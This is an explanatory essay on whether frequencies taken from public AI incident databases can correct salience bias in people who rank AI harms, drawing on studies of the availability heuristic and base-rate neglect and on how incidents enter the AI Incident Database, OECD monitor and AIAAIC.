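# AI incident records as base rates for ranking harms, and the bias in what gets reported

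## Salience, base rates and records of AI incidents

People who develop, regulate or study AI systems often have to rank the harms those systems can cause. A company drafting a safety policy decides which requests its model will refuse and which only call for care. A team writing guidelines for annotators, who label model outputs for use in training, decides which faults count as serious. Some developers also ask members of the public which harms a model's rules should put first. These judgments shape the behaviour of systems that millions of people may use.

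A rater here is anyone who makes such a judgement, whether an annotator, survey respondent or expert panellist. Raters rarely have statistics at hand, so they work from memory, which favours salient harms, meaning those that come to mind readily whatever their actual frequency. A reader remembers for years that a teenager died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, but probably forgets software that underpays thousands of benefit claimants by a few pounds a month. One proposed remedy is to show raters how often each harm occurs, using figures from public databases of AI incidents or from AI companies' own usage data. The errors such figures could correct depend on how people judge frequency without them, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s.

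### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, described the availability heuristic, in which people estimate how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. For example, a person might estimate a town's divorce rate by recalling divorces among their acquaintances. The heuristic usually works well because frequent events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. People also judge this ease of recall quite accurately. In one study, subjects had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. Across 16 categories, their average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers that people actually produced. The heuristic misleads people when something other than frequency makes an instance easy to recall.

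Tversky and Kahneman isolated the effect using five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) that occur more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Words that begin with K are easier to recall than words with K in third place. Of 152 subjects, 105 judged the first position more likely for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that a letter appeared first twice as often as third. Paying people for accuracy in a variant of the task made no difference.

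People can use the availability heuristic even when they have no memories to draw on. A group of ten people can form as many committees of eight as committees of two, since every choice of two members leaves eight behind. Yet when subjects estimated the number of possible committees, their estimates fell as the committees grew, apparently because small committees are easier to picture. A rater who has never heard of a case of some AI harm, and has to imagine one, could make a similar error. A hijacked drone is much easier to picture than the slow loss of diagnostic skill in a profession that relies on software.

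### Causes of death in people's estimates and in the newspaper

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested how well people judge the frequency of causes of death, using national mortality statistics to check their answers. The study covered 41 causes, from rarities such as botulism to heart disease, arranged in 106 pairs. For each pair, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, said which cause killed more Americans and by what factor. The researchers regarded the League members as representative of the best-informed citizens in the community.

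Both groups could generally pick the more common cause of death when it killed at least twice as many people as the other. They got 71 and 77 per cent of the pairs right on average, but some of their errors were large. Stroke killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members chose it. Suicide was 30 per cent more common than homicide, and about a third of each group chose it. On average, the students judged tornadoes to be a more common cause of death than asthma, which killed about twenty times as many people.

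A wrong answer to a pair doesn't show which of the two causes the subject misjudged. Another 74 people therefore estimated yearly deaths directly, after learning one true figure as a starting point, either 50,000 deaths in motor vehicle accidents or 1,000 by electrocution. The team also counted the deaths reported in Eugene's daily newspaper, the *Register-Guard*, on 184 days spread over a year. The table compares some of the figures that Lichtenstein and colleagues collected. Its estimates are geometric means from the group that knew the motor vehicle figure.

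| Cause of death | Actual US deaths per year | Estimated US deaths per year | Deaths in the newspaper, 184 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 715 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |
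| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 | 111 |

The estimates contain two overlapping distortions. The first, which the researchers called the primary bias, is that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. In this group, the switch came at around 800 deaths a year. This bias preserves the order of the causes but shrinks the gaps between them, so a rater who shared it would judge two harms to be similarly common even if one occurred a thousand times as often as the other.

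They used "secondary bias" for the remaining differences between estimates for causes of similar true frequency, and this bias does change the ranking. The distinction is needed for cases like homicide, where the average estimate was too low but still about twice what the general curve would predict for a cause that common. The estimate for diabetes was a third of the predicted value. Estimates for floods, tornadoes, car accidents and cancer were also high relative to the curve, while those for asthma, tuberculosis, stroke and heart disease were low.

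Coverage in the *Register-Guard* was skewed in the same direction. Nineteen of the 41 causes, including diabetes, breast cancer and tuberculosis, never appeared in it. Homicide got 5,043 square inches and suicide got 357. Disease killed 15 times as many Americans as accidents did, but the newspaper reported more than six accident deaths for every death from disease. Lichtenstein and colleagues tried eight measures as predictors of the secondary bias in the direct estimates. The number of deaths reported in the newspaper had the highest correlation with that bias, at 0.59 in one group and 0.56 in the other.

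In a 1979 companion article, *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death*, two members of the team, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, compared coverage with mortality and with people's estimates of it, and found a similar skew in a second newspaper. The skew has lasted. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* compares American deaths in 2023 with coverage in three outlets. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 per cent of the deaths and 7 per cent of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times.

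It is at best unsettled whether skewed coverage also skews people's judgement, though textbooks usually conclude that it does. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched for replications that had measured both media coverage and frequency judgements for at least half of the causes of death in the original 1978 study. He found two, with 45 participants in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. He then sorted the causes into dramatic and undramatic ones and compared their ranks by actual deaths, by coverage and by people's estimates. The media over-represented dramatic causes in all three datasets, but people reliably overestimated them only in the 1978 data. Taken together, the datasets favoured the conclusion that people's judgements are not distorted in this way. Further analyses suggested that people draw on deaths in their own social circle more than on the news. Pachur calls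 his rank-based measure conservative, so it may miss finer distortions.

It is hard to say how far that reassurance applies to AI, since these studies were about death, not technology. Nearly every adult knows somebody who died of heart disease, but very few know anybody arrested because of a faulty face match. For harms like that, raters have no cases from their own lives to compare with the headlines, so they may rely on the headlines more than Pachur's participants did. The opposite seems likely for a chatbot's everyday mistakes, since most users have seen many of them.

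If salience misleads raters, the easiest fix would be to warn them. Lichtenstein and colleagues tried this twice. They told 30 students that vividness, personal memory and publicity distort such estimates, asked them to resist these influences, and gave them 31 pairs to judge. The warned students had the highest share of correct answers on 10 pairs, an unwarned control group on 12, and the subjects of the original experiment on 9. In a second attempt, people saw earlier subjects' wrong answers to 19 pairs and tried to improve on them. Those who also received an explanation of the bias, with worked examples, improved 53.8 per cent of the answers, compared with 52.4 per cent for those who received no explanation. The researchers concluded that changing the task was more promising than urging people to avoid the bias, and mentioned a scale on which familiar events serve as markers. Giving raters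 actual frequencies is a larger change of the same kind.

### What a base rate consists of

A base rate is how often an event occurs in a defined population or amount of use. It is the number of events (the numerator) divided by the number of people or amount of activity in which those events could have happened (the denominator). The reference class is the group of people or situations used for both counts.

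In the statistics that Lichtenstein's team used, for example, motor vehicle accidents killed 27,000 out of every 100 million US residents each year, or roughly one person in 3,700. The numerator is a year's deaths, the denominator is the population, and the reference class is everyone who lives in the country. A sales representative who drives all day belongs to a more dangerous class, and a nursing home resident who seldom goes out belongs to a safer one, so one in 3,700 is a poor estimate of either person's risk. Dividing deaths by miles driven instead measures the danger per mile, which can fall in a year when total deaths rise because people drove more.

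The same choices arise with AI. The number of users who received dangerous medical advice from a chatbot means little without a denominator. That denominator could reasonably be all conversations, all medical conversations or all users with a serious illness, and these will give very different rates.

### Frequency, severity and priority

Even a perfect base rate would not rank harms by itself. Frequency is how often a harm occurs. Severity is how bad one occurrence is for the people it strikes. Priority is how much effort the harm deserves compared with others, and it depends on frequency and severity together with further matters, such as whether anyone can prevent the harm and whether the victims can recover. The simplest way to combine the first two is to multiply them:

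expected harm = frequency × average severity

Ranking harms by multiplying frequency by severity requires a common unit for harms as different as a lost hour and a lost life. No database contains one, so the severity scale is a value judgement.

A pair of causes from the 1978 study shows that a harm's frequency can be a poor guide to its priority. Smallpox had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, while smallpox vaccination killed about eight people a year. When asked which was the more likely cause of death, only 26 per cent of the students chose the vaccine. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people were instead judging how likely someone is to die after catching smallpox. The majority were wrong about frequency, but their answer was reasonable as a hint about priorities, because vaccination was a large part of why nobody was dying of smallpox. A health department that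 ranked threats by recent deaths would have put the disease at the bottom of its list.

A rater who ranks a rare harm first has not necessarily made a mistake, because she may know it is rare and still think it is terrible. A base rate gives her a reason to change the ranking only if she ranked the harm first because she believed it was common.

### Records as a counterweight to memory

Two kinds of record could supply the frequencies, and one is the incident database. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in actual or alleged harm. An incident database is a public collection of these events, and its editors compile it mostly from news reports. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced one such database, the AI Incident Database, as a project of the Partnership on AI, an organisation of technology companies and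 civil society groups.

Deployment telemetry is the data a company collects on how people use its AI systems and how those systems behave, such as the share of conversations that an automated filter flags as requests for help with fraud. The company knows how many conversations took place, so it has a denominator for calculating rates. But telemetry covers only that company's products, and outsiders see only what the company publishes.

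The proposal is to show raters the frequencies from these records when they rank harms, so that they rely less on whatever they happen to remember. *Accounting for Availability Biases in Information Visualization* (Dimara, Dragicevic and Bezerianos, 2016) sketches the general idea with an imaginary voter who must choose between a costly counter-terrorism policy and a health policy centred on cancer, and who first explores a chart of the causes of death in her country. The paper does not test the idea. It also describes a risk that a chart scaled purely by the number of people affected could lead viewers to judge by that number alone, and so to favour a large group with a milder problem over a small group in desperate need. Raters who see incident frequencies could likewise rank AI harms by frequency alone.

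McGregor designed his database to answer the question "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system", not to measure frequency. His example of a user is a product manager planning a recommender system for children, who finds the case in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos and writes her requirements accordingly. One good case is enough for that purpose. McGregor also hoped that researchers would follow trends across many incidents, and mentioned that a search for "policing" returned 14 of them. To turn that count into a rate, someone would have to know how many police forces use such systems and how often. Aviation, whose accident records he took as a model, has that kind of information, which is why he could report that deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970.

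The numerator may also be unreliable, because the frequencies taken from AI incident records may contain the same bias they would be used to correct. Lichtenstein's team could show the skew in people's estimates, and in the *Register-Guard*, because the mortality statistics came from a separate source. A tally from the newspaper would have given 278 homicides, 29 suicides and no deaths from diabetes. AI harms have no register comparable to the mortality statistics. The incident databases rely largely on the press, and McGregor himself observed that the incidents with more reports are typically "more damaging, more sensational, or both".

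## Ways of showing incident evidence to people who rate harms

Someone who wants to use the available counts, despite their faults, to correct raters' judgement can follow a simple four-step procedure. First, the organiser lists harms, such as bad medical advice, help with fraud and leaks of private data. Second, she gives each a frequency taken from an incident database or a company's telemetry. Third, raters rank the harms from memory. Fourth, they see the frequencies and may revise their ranking.

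The choice of categories and the order of the steps can decide the result. A broad category such as "safety" will collect more incidents than a narrow one such as "wrongful arrest", so whoever draws up the list influences which harms look common. If raters rank the harms before they see any figures, the organiser can measure how much each person's ranking changes. But some people will defend their first answer, and others will change it because they guess that the organiser wants them to. If raters see the figures first, they have no earlier answer to defend, but the organiser then needs a second group, which sees no figures, to learn whether the figures made any difference.

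### Cases and rates

An organiser could also show raters cases instead of rates. A case is an account of a single event, such as an arrest after a faulty face match. It can show a rater that a harm is possible, how it happened and who suffered. Even a thousand cases don't give a rate, because they lack a denominator.

Most existing work with incident records shows people cases to help them think of harms they would otherwise miss. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, argued that AI failures recur largely because developers haven't heard of earlier ones and so fail to imagine them in a new product. They cite Google software that tagged Black people as gorillas in 2015 and a Meta system that labelled videos of Black men as primates in 2021.

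It makes sense to show a case to a developer who has never thought of the harm it involves. But a rater who already gives too much weight to memorable harms could give them even more after seeing another vivid case.

### Software that finds similar incidents

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) introduces a tool for people who make AI applications by writing prompts, many of whom have no training in computer science. When a user writes a prompt, for example for an English-to-French translator, Farsight converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for news reports in the AI Incident Database with similar embeddings. A warning symbol appears beside the prompt, and clicking it opens a sidebar with the matching reports and a language model's suggestions of possible uses and harms. The user can then open and edit a diagram of uses, affected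 people and harms.

A preliminary study with ten prompt writers at Google suggests that the tool meets a need. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they typically considered harms while writing prompts, but none of the six without it said so. When all ten rated the helpfulness of possible features, uses generated by a language model scored 4.1 on average, related incidents scored 3.3, and a feed of the latest incidents came last at 2.4.

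In the main study, with 42 participants, Wang and colleagues found that people were better at identifying a prompt's potential harms on their own after using Farsight. Participants also paid more attention to end users and to harms beyond the most immediate ones. These are good results for a tool meant to help people imagine more harms, but they don't show whether participants got better at judging how common those harms are. The similarity between a prompt and a news report doesn't indicate how common a harm is either.

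Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, went further and built a system that ranks 2,034 incidents by how well each one transfers to a given product. The incidents come from AIAAIC, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, first describes every product and incident using eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. The system then scores each pair of product and incident:

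relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜ × text similarity + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature and 0 if they don't. The βs are weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Sharing a type of technology adds the most to the total (a weight of 1.178), followed by sharing a field of use (1.058). GPT-4o rated 50,000 pairs on six qualities, including contextual relevance and exploitability, and the model was trained to predict the average rating. By default, the user sees the five incidents with the highest scores.

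Tang and colleagues compared these recommendations with a simpler method that matches descriptions by text alone. GPT-4o judged the results and chose the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 comparisons. This is weaker evidence for RiskLens because GPT-4o had also supplied the training ratings, so the system may partly have learned to pick incidents that GPT-4o rates highly. A human rater from the team checked 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of them.

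The formula does not account for how often a failure occurs, so a developer gets five incidents whether the failure has affected one in ten similar products or one in a million. RiskLens displays ratings for "likelihood", harmfulness and urgency beside each incident. Tang and colleagues define the likelihood rating as the "assessed plausibility" of a similar failure in the new product, and users can adjust it, but a user could easily mistake it for an observed frequency.

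Their data also show why an observed frequency would be hard to supply. The first batch covers 18 months and contains 346 incidents and 9,688 products. The second covers the next 20 months and contains 1,688 incidents but only 755 new products. The number of incidents per product is more than sixty times as high in the second batch, much more likely because the researchers changed what they collected than because products became that much more dangerous.

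In the user study, 21 people with some experience of AI each chose or invented a product and drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks. They then used RiskLens and revised the diagram if they wished. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 dimensions, including completeness, rigour and confidence. They agreed fairly strongly that they now considered a broader range of risks and relied more on evidence (both averaged 4.24), but were less sure that they had become better at setting priorities (3.52). The study had no control group and no independent rating of the plans, so an hour or two of thinking about risk without RiskLens might have produced the same improvement.

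Some participants based their scores directly on the cases. One began with a list based on intuition and then reasoned that "these are real cases, so I should adjust my scores based on that evidence". Adjusting them makes sense if he had doubted that the harms could happen at all. But if the scores were supposed to reflect how often the harms happen, he was using the availability heuristic, with examples from a database instead of from memory.

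### Students and the incident that grabs their attention

In a graduate course on the social and ethical implications of AI, Feffer and colleagues studied how working with incident reports affects people's priorities. Before the class, students chose which of seven values, such as fairness or privacy, was the most urgent to address. In class, each student read the summaries of ten incidents on a different page of the AI Incident Database. Students were told to pick the one that "grabs your attention", for instance because it was surprising or could have a large impact, and to study it closely. Teams of four then searched for an incident missing from the database. Afterwards, the students chose the most urgent value again.

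Thirty students answered both times. The table sets their choices beside the researchers' classification of 31 incidents that students had picked.

| Value | Most urgent, before | Most urgent, after | Incidents picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Fairness | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Accountability and governance | 3 | 6 | not applicable |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
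| Performance and efficiency | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Human autonomy | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The students' priorities shifted towards safety and accountability. Feffer and colleagues suspected that this happened because the database was full of reports such as autonomous vehicle accidents, and because in most cases those responsible faced no serious consequences. If they are right, the mix of reports in the database shaped the students' priorities. The breadth of the categories may also have contributed. The definition of safety that the students saw covered reliable performance as well as physical, emotional and psychological harm, so a large share of any list of AI failures would fall under it.

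The evidence for this is weak, however. Eighteen of the 30 students didn't change their answer. Two statistical tests of the overall shift gave p-values of 0.22 and 0.34, so chance could easily have produced it, though such tests need far more than 30 people to detect a modest effect. The study had no control group, and the students had talked to each other. Their priorities also didn't simply follow the incidents, since five of the incidents picked concerned autonomy but no student ranked it first. The rise in accountability varied with students' earlier training. Half of the ten students who had studied AI ethics before chose it afterwards, compared with one of the other twenty.

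The students' comments are better evidence that the exercise increased their sense of urgency. Two thirds said it had made them more motivated to take the course, and none said it had made them less motivated. One said she hadn't realised there were so many incidents in industries where she didn't expect them. Feffer and colleagues concluded that the database helps students understand the "magnitude and severity" of AI harms. Students could plausibly learn about severity, since the reports describe what happened to the victims. Magnitude is harder to learn from a list without a denominator, and the researchers didn't test whether the students' ideas about it had become more accurate.

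This exercise probably reduced the effect of salience in some ways and added to it in others. Before the class, most students had learned about worrying uses of AI through social media and personal encounters. The researchers assigned each student a fixed page of the database so that students wouldn't see only the latest incidents. The stories they read therefore no longer depended on what they had come across themselves, and were less familiar. One student had long worried about facial recognition but didn't know that entertainment venues used it until she saw two incidents about lawyers banned from venues in New York. But students then had to choose the most striking of their ten incidents, and they studied only that one in detail. A random choice would have been a fairer sample of the database, though not of the harms that occur.

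### What chatbot users notice and miss

A survey of American adults gives a better idea of which failures people think of unaided. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, wrote 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, basing many of them on incidents in public databases. Each was meant to illustrate one of 12 kinds of failure, and eight experts checked whether it did. In one scenario, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for nut-free recipes, and Waso offers one that contains nuts. Each of the 960 participants saw a single scenario. Half read only how someone used Waso, not how it failed, and had to say what could go wrong.

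Their answers concentrated on faults that users can see on the screen. Poor or unsatisfactory output appeared in 27.8 per cent of answers, and hallucination, where a system presents made-up information as fact, in 26.7 per cent. Few people mentioned malicious use or improper data collection, although both are common in publicly reported incidents. Li and colleagues attribute this to experience, because users regularly see wrong answers but can't see how a company obtained its training data. People who didn't use generative AI mentioned data collection more often, and it may have been one reason some of them avoided the technology.

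Showing these people incident statistics may correct their blind spots about data collection, which users cannot observe. But those blind spots are judged against an earlier analysis of publicly reported incidents, and a wrong date or a clumsy summary will almost never make the news. For people who meet such errors every week, incident counts could make their ratings less accurate by shifting them towards harms that are more newsworthy and less common.

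The survey also has its own biases. Participants may have mentioned malicious use less often because most scenarios cast them as Waso's user, and few people imagine themselves as the criminal. Also, 85 per cent of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey.

The other half of the participants read about both the use and the failure, and judged how likely something similar was in the real world. They tended to give the highest ratings to failures in how people use AI, such as students handing in essays that a chatbot wrote. Everyone who read that scenario considered it very likely. Failures of use are also the most frequent type in the incident reports, and Li and colleagues suggest that news coverage may explain the match. Asking people what could go wrong can therefore yield different priorities from asking them how likely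 a given failure is, even within one survey.

Li and colleagues also found that most participants rated both the failures and their consequences as likely. In an earlier survey that asked about risks in general terms, people considered most of them unlikely. Li and colleagues suspect that the stories made the difference. The two surveys differed in too many other ways to confirm this, but it is consistent with an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. When people estimated how many different committees could be formed from a group, they gave higher numbers for committee sizes that were easier to picture.

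The choice of story also affected which harms people named. The nut allergy scenario and one about a trivia quiz both illustrate a lapse in common-sense reasoning, but participants associated the first with bodily injury and the second with lost time and false beliefs. An organiser who shows raters a few examples before they start therefore partly determines which harms they name. Farsight and RiskLens could have the same influence, since both generate scenarios for their users.

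### Whether people use the frequencies they receive

Showing people rates would keep a good story from swaying them, but only if they take the rates into account. The classic evidence that people often don't is in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told subjects that psychologists had written short descriptions of 100 professionals. One group was told that these were 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. Everyone then read the same few descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer.

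The estimates averaged about 50 per cent in the first group and 55 per cent in the second. They should have been much further apart, because a description that justifies an estimate of 50 per cent when there are 30 engineers justifies about 84 per cent when there are 70. Favouring details about an individual case over the base rate became known as base-rate neglect. Both groups gave a median estimate of 50 per cent even for a description written to reveal nothing about the man's profession. Subjects used the proportions correctly when they had no description.

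That last result matters most for designing a display of AI harms. People understood the proportion and were willing to use it, but a description drew their attention away from it. They could likewise overlook a rate shown next to an account of a bereaved family.

Kahneman and Tversky's result applies only partly here, because their subjects had to combine a proportion with other evidence to judge one person. A rater who wants to know which harm is more common has a much easier task, since they can read off the answer. A later review, *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (Koehler, 1996), also softened the original finding. It concluded that people rarely ignore base rates entirely, and that how much they use them depends on the structure of the task and how the information is presented.

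The way evidence is presented can make a large difference to how people judge a risk. A standard problem in this research concerns a woman whose mammogram is positive. The probability of breast cancer in her group is 1 per cent, the test detects 80 per cent of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. Most people who see these percentages greatly overestimate her risk. The same information can be given as counts. Out of 1,000 women, ten have breast cancer, and eight of those ten test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So eight of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or just under 8 per cent. Counts like these, which keep each subgroup within the larger group it came from, are called natural frequencies.

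Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students 15 problems of this kind. The students reasoned correctly in 16 per cent of cases with percentages and 46 per cent with natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled 35 articles in a meta-analysis and confirmed the benefit, but found lower success rates. About 4 per cent of people solved such problems with percentages and 24 per cent with natural frequencies, so about three quarters still got them wrong with the better format.

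Some figures about AI can be misread in the same way as the mammogram problem. If a company reports that its filter flagged 1 per cent of conversations as attempted fraud, a rater may think that 1 per cent of conversations were attempted fraud. When fraud is rare, most of the flagged conversations could be innocent. Reporting the number of real attempts and false alarms per 10,000 conversations would show this. It would not correct errors in the counts, and a clear format may make raters trust a bad number more than they should.

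### Exercises without frequencies

The best-known attempts by AI companies to involve the public seem not to have used incident figures. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), more than 1,000 people in various countries ranked alternative responses to the same prompts, and OpenAI compared their preferences with its own rules for model behaviour.

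Neither company's account mentions telling participants how often any harm occurs. That information matters more in Anthropic's exercise, because people who propose rules have to decide for themselves which dangers are worth a rule. People comparing two answers to a fixed prompt can judge them without knowing how common such prompts are.

No published experiment appears to have given raters the frequencies of AI incidents and measured whether their ranking of harms changed. Relevant work is spread across psychology, human–computer interaction and AI governance, so one could exist that is described in different terms. The case for showing rates rests on studies of other judgments, such as whether someone is an engineer or a lawyer and what a mammogram result means. It would be worth including specialists in such an experiment, because salience may affect them too. In *Prioritization of Risks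 from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, over-reliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity, and the researchers name salience as one possible reason.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes the closest recent experiment, a test of notices that alert people to risks while they use a chatbot. The notices made participants less inclined to think the chatbot's responses were correct, but left their overall trust in chatbots largely intact. One participant still had fairly high trust but was more aware of when something might need checking. Showing raters incident frequencies could have a similarly narrow effect. A rater might accept that a harm is rarer than she thought but still rank it first. To detect this, researchers would have to ask about frequency and priority separately.

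## How an AI harm becomes a database entry, and what news selection does to the counts

Anyone who wanted to show raters how often AI harms occur would probably take the figures from one of three public collections: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, or the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. All three rely mainly on published news, but they define incidents and choose entries differently, so the same harm can look common in one and rare in another.

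### Three databases and what they count

The AI Incident Database accepts any event in which an AI system plays a part in alleged "harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment. The harm need not be proven, and near misses count, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the definition.

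Few people submit reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 5,866 submissions, 4,932 from 123 named contributors and the rest anonymous. Most contributors send in an article when they happen to read one, rather than searching for incidents. By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents.

Editors try to give each event one entry, however many articles discuss it. This works well for a car crash but badly for harms that go on for years or affect thousands of people. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. Nobody can say exactly when the harm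 began or ended, and each family could count as a separate incident. The database has one entry for the whole affair and one for a Tesla that mistook the Moon for a yellow traffic light, so the two add equally to a count of incidents.

The OECD's monitor leaves these decisions to software. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, discards the AI-related events that seem to involve neither harm nor danger. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software then classifies the individual articles, and if most of them get a different label from the event, it relabels the event to match. Another model then compares each new event with the ten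 most similar ones in the monitor and merges those that belong together.

The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Hazards made up 37 per cent of the entries in the OECD's incident monitor when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, so the monitor's headline total includes potential harms as well as actual ones.

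In mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards, some of which stretch the definitions. One incident was an attempted voice-cloning scam in Greece, in which the intended victim recognized the scam and locked the scammer in a room. The hazards included United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and a military robot company's failure to pay its staff after the chief executive borrowed company money to buy a house.

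The monitor can also count one event several times. It collects articles for four days after an event and is likely to record later ones as a separate event. A death reported in March may be in the news again in June because of a lawsuit, and in October as part of a feature on chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. A language model found 77 matches for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained.

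AIAAIC, short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", also takes submissions from the public and reviews them before publication. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and is a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, so an event that stays private doesn't qualify. AIAAIC also collects controversies, including cases of scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions, which Agarwal and Nene say would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

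| Collection | What it includes | Who or what selects entries | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms involving an AI system | Contributors and human editors | 1,460 incidents by mid-2026 |
| OECD monitor | Actual harms (incidents) and plausible future harms (hazards) | News software and language models | About 19,051 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026 |
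| AIAAIC | Sudden public events, and controversies, involving AI, algorithms or automation | Contributors and human reviewers | 905 incidents in May 2024; RiskLens later drew on 2,034 |

MIT's AI Incident Tracker, sometimes mentioned as a fourth source, uses the entries of the AI Incident Database. A language model labels each entry by the kind of risk and its cause, so that users can see, for example, whether scams are rising faster than discrimination. The labels make the database easier to search but don't fill its gaps, and they add some uncertainty. Mengesha and colleagues had three people judge whether entries described injuries caused by autonomous vehicles. The average agreement among the three was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was somewhat higher, at 0.69, though the researchers warn that the test was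 too small to prove much.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Most harms never reach any of these collections. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route as a funnel with six filters, all of which a harm must pass. They contrast the route for a shocking reply from an American chatbot with the route for a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes.

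- **Detection.** Someone must be able to notice the harm. The chatbot's user sees the reply on the screen, but a person who is refused a loan sees only the refusal, which looks unfair only beside the bank's decisions about other people.
- **Attribution.** Someone must recognise that an AI system was at fault. The applicant may blame the bank's staff or their own finances.
- **Recording.** A record must exist and survive. The chatbot's user can take a screenshot, while the bank may replace the model and delete its old scores.
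- **Disclosure and reporting.** The record must reach somebody who will report it. A screenshot can go viral within hours. The bank has every reason to keep its records private.
- **Capture.** The database must pick up the report, which is less likely if it appeared only in a local newspaper in a language that no contributor reads.
- **Scope.** The report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

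The inclusion probability is the chance that a harm of a given kind, once it has occurred, is recorded in a given database. A harm must pass six filters to be recorded, so the inclusion probability is the product of the chances of passing each filter, given that the harm has passed all the earlier ones. The table uses invented figures to show how many harms remain after each filter.

| | Shocking chatbot replies: chance of passing | Replies remaining | Unfair credit decisions: chance of passing | Decisions remaining |
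|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms that occur | | 200 | | 100,000 |
| Detection | 0.9 | 180 | 0.5 | 50,000 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 162 | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 146 | 0.5 | 2,500 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 0.9 | 131 | 0.1 | 250 |
| Capture | 0.9 | 118 | 0.2 | 50 |
| Scope | 0.9 | 106 | 0.8 | 40 |

The unfair credit decisions are 500 times as common as the shocking replies, but they produce less than half as many entries. The filters cause this gap together, because their pass rates multiply. Even the strictest filters let through one case in ten, but a credit decision has only a 0.04 per cent chance of passing all of them, compared with 53 per cent for a shocking reply.

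A count can also rise when the amount of harm stays the same. In the same example, suppose a new law makes banks tell applicants when software has scored them, and the chance of attribution doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. The database would then receive 80 entries instead of 40, and a chart would show unfair credit decisions doubling even though banks made no more of them than before.

In principle, an analyst could recover the true number by dividing the count by the inclusion probability. Forty entries divided by 0.0004 is 100,000. But reliable inclusion probabilities don't exist for AI harms, and a wrong guess can be worse than no correction. An analyst who guessed 0.004 would estimate 10,000 decisions instead of 100,000. The example may also overstate the count of credit decisions, because it treats each one as a possible entry. If editors combined all 40 into a single entry, as they did with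 the Dutch families, the database would show only one incident of harm from credit decisions, compared with 106 of the other harm.

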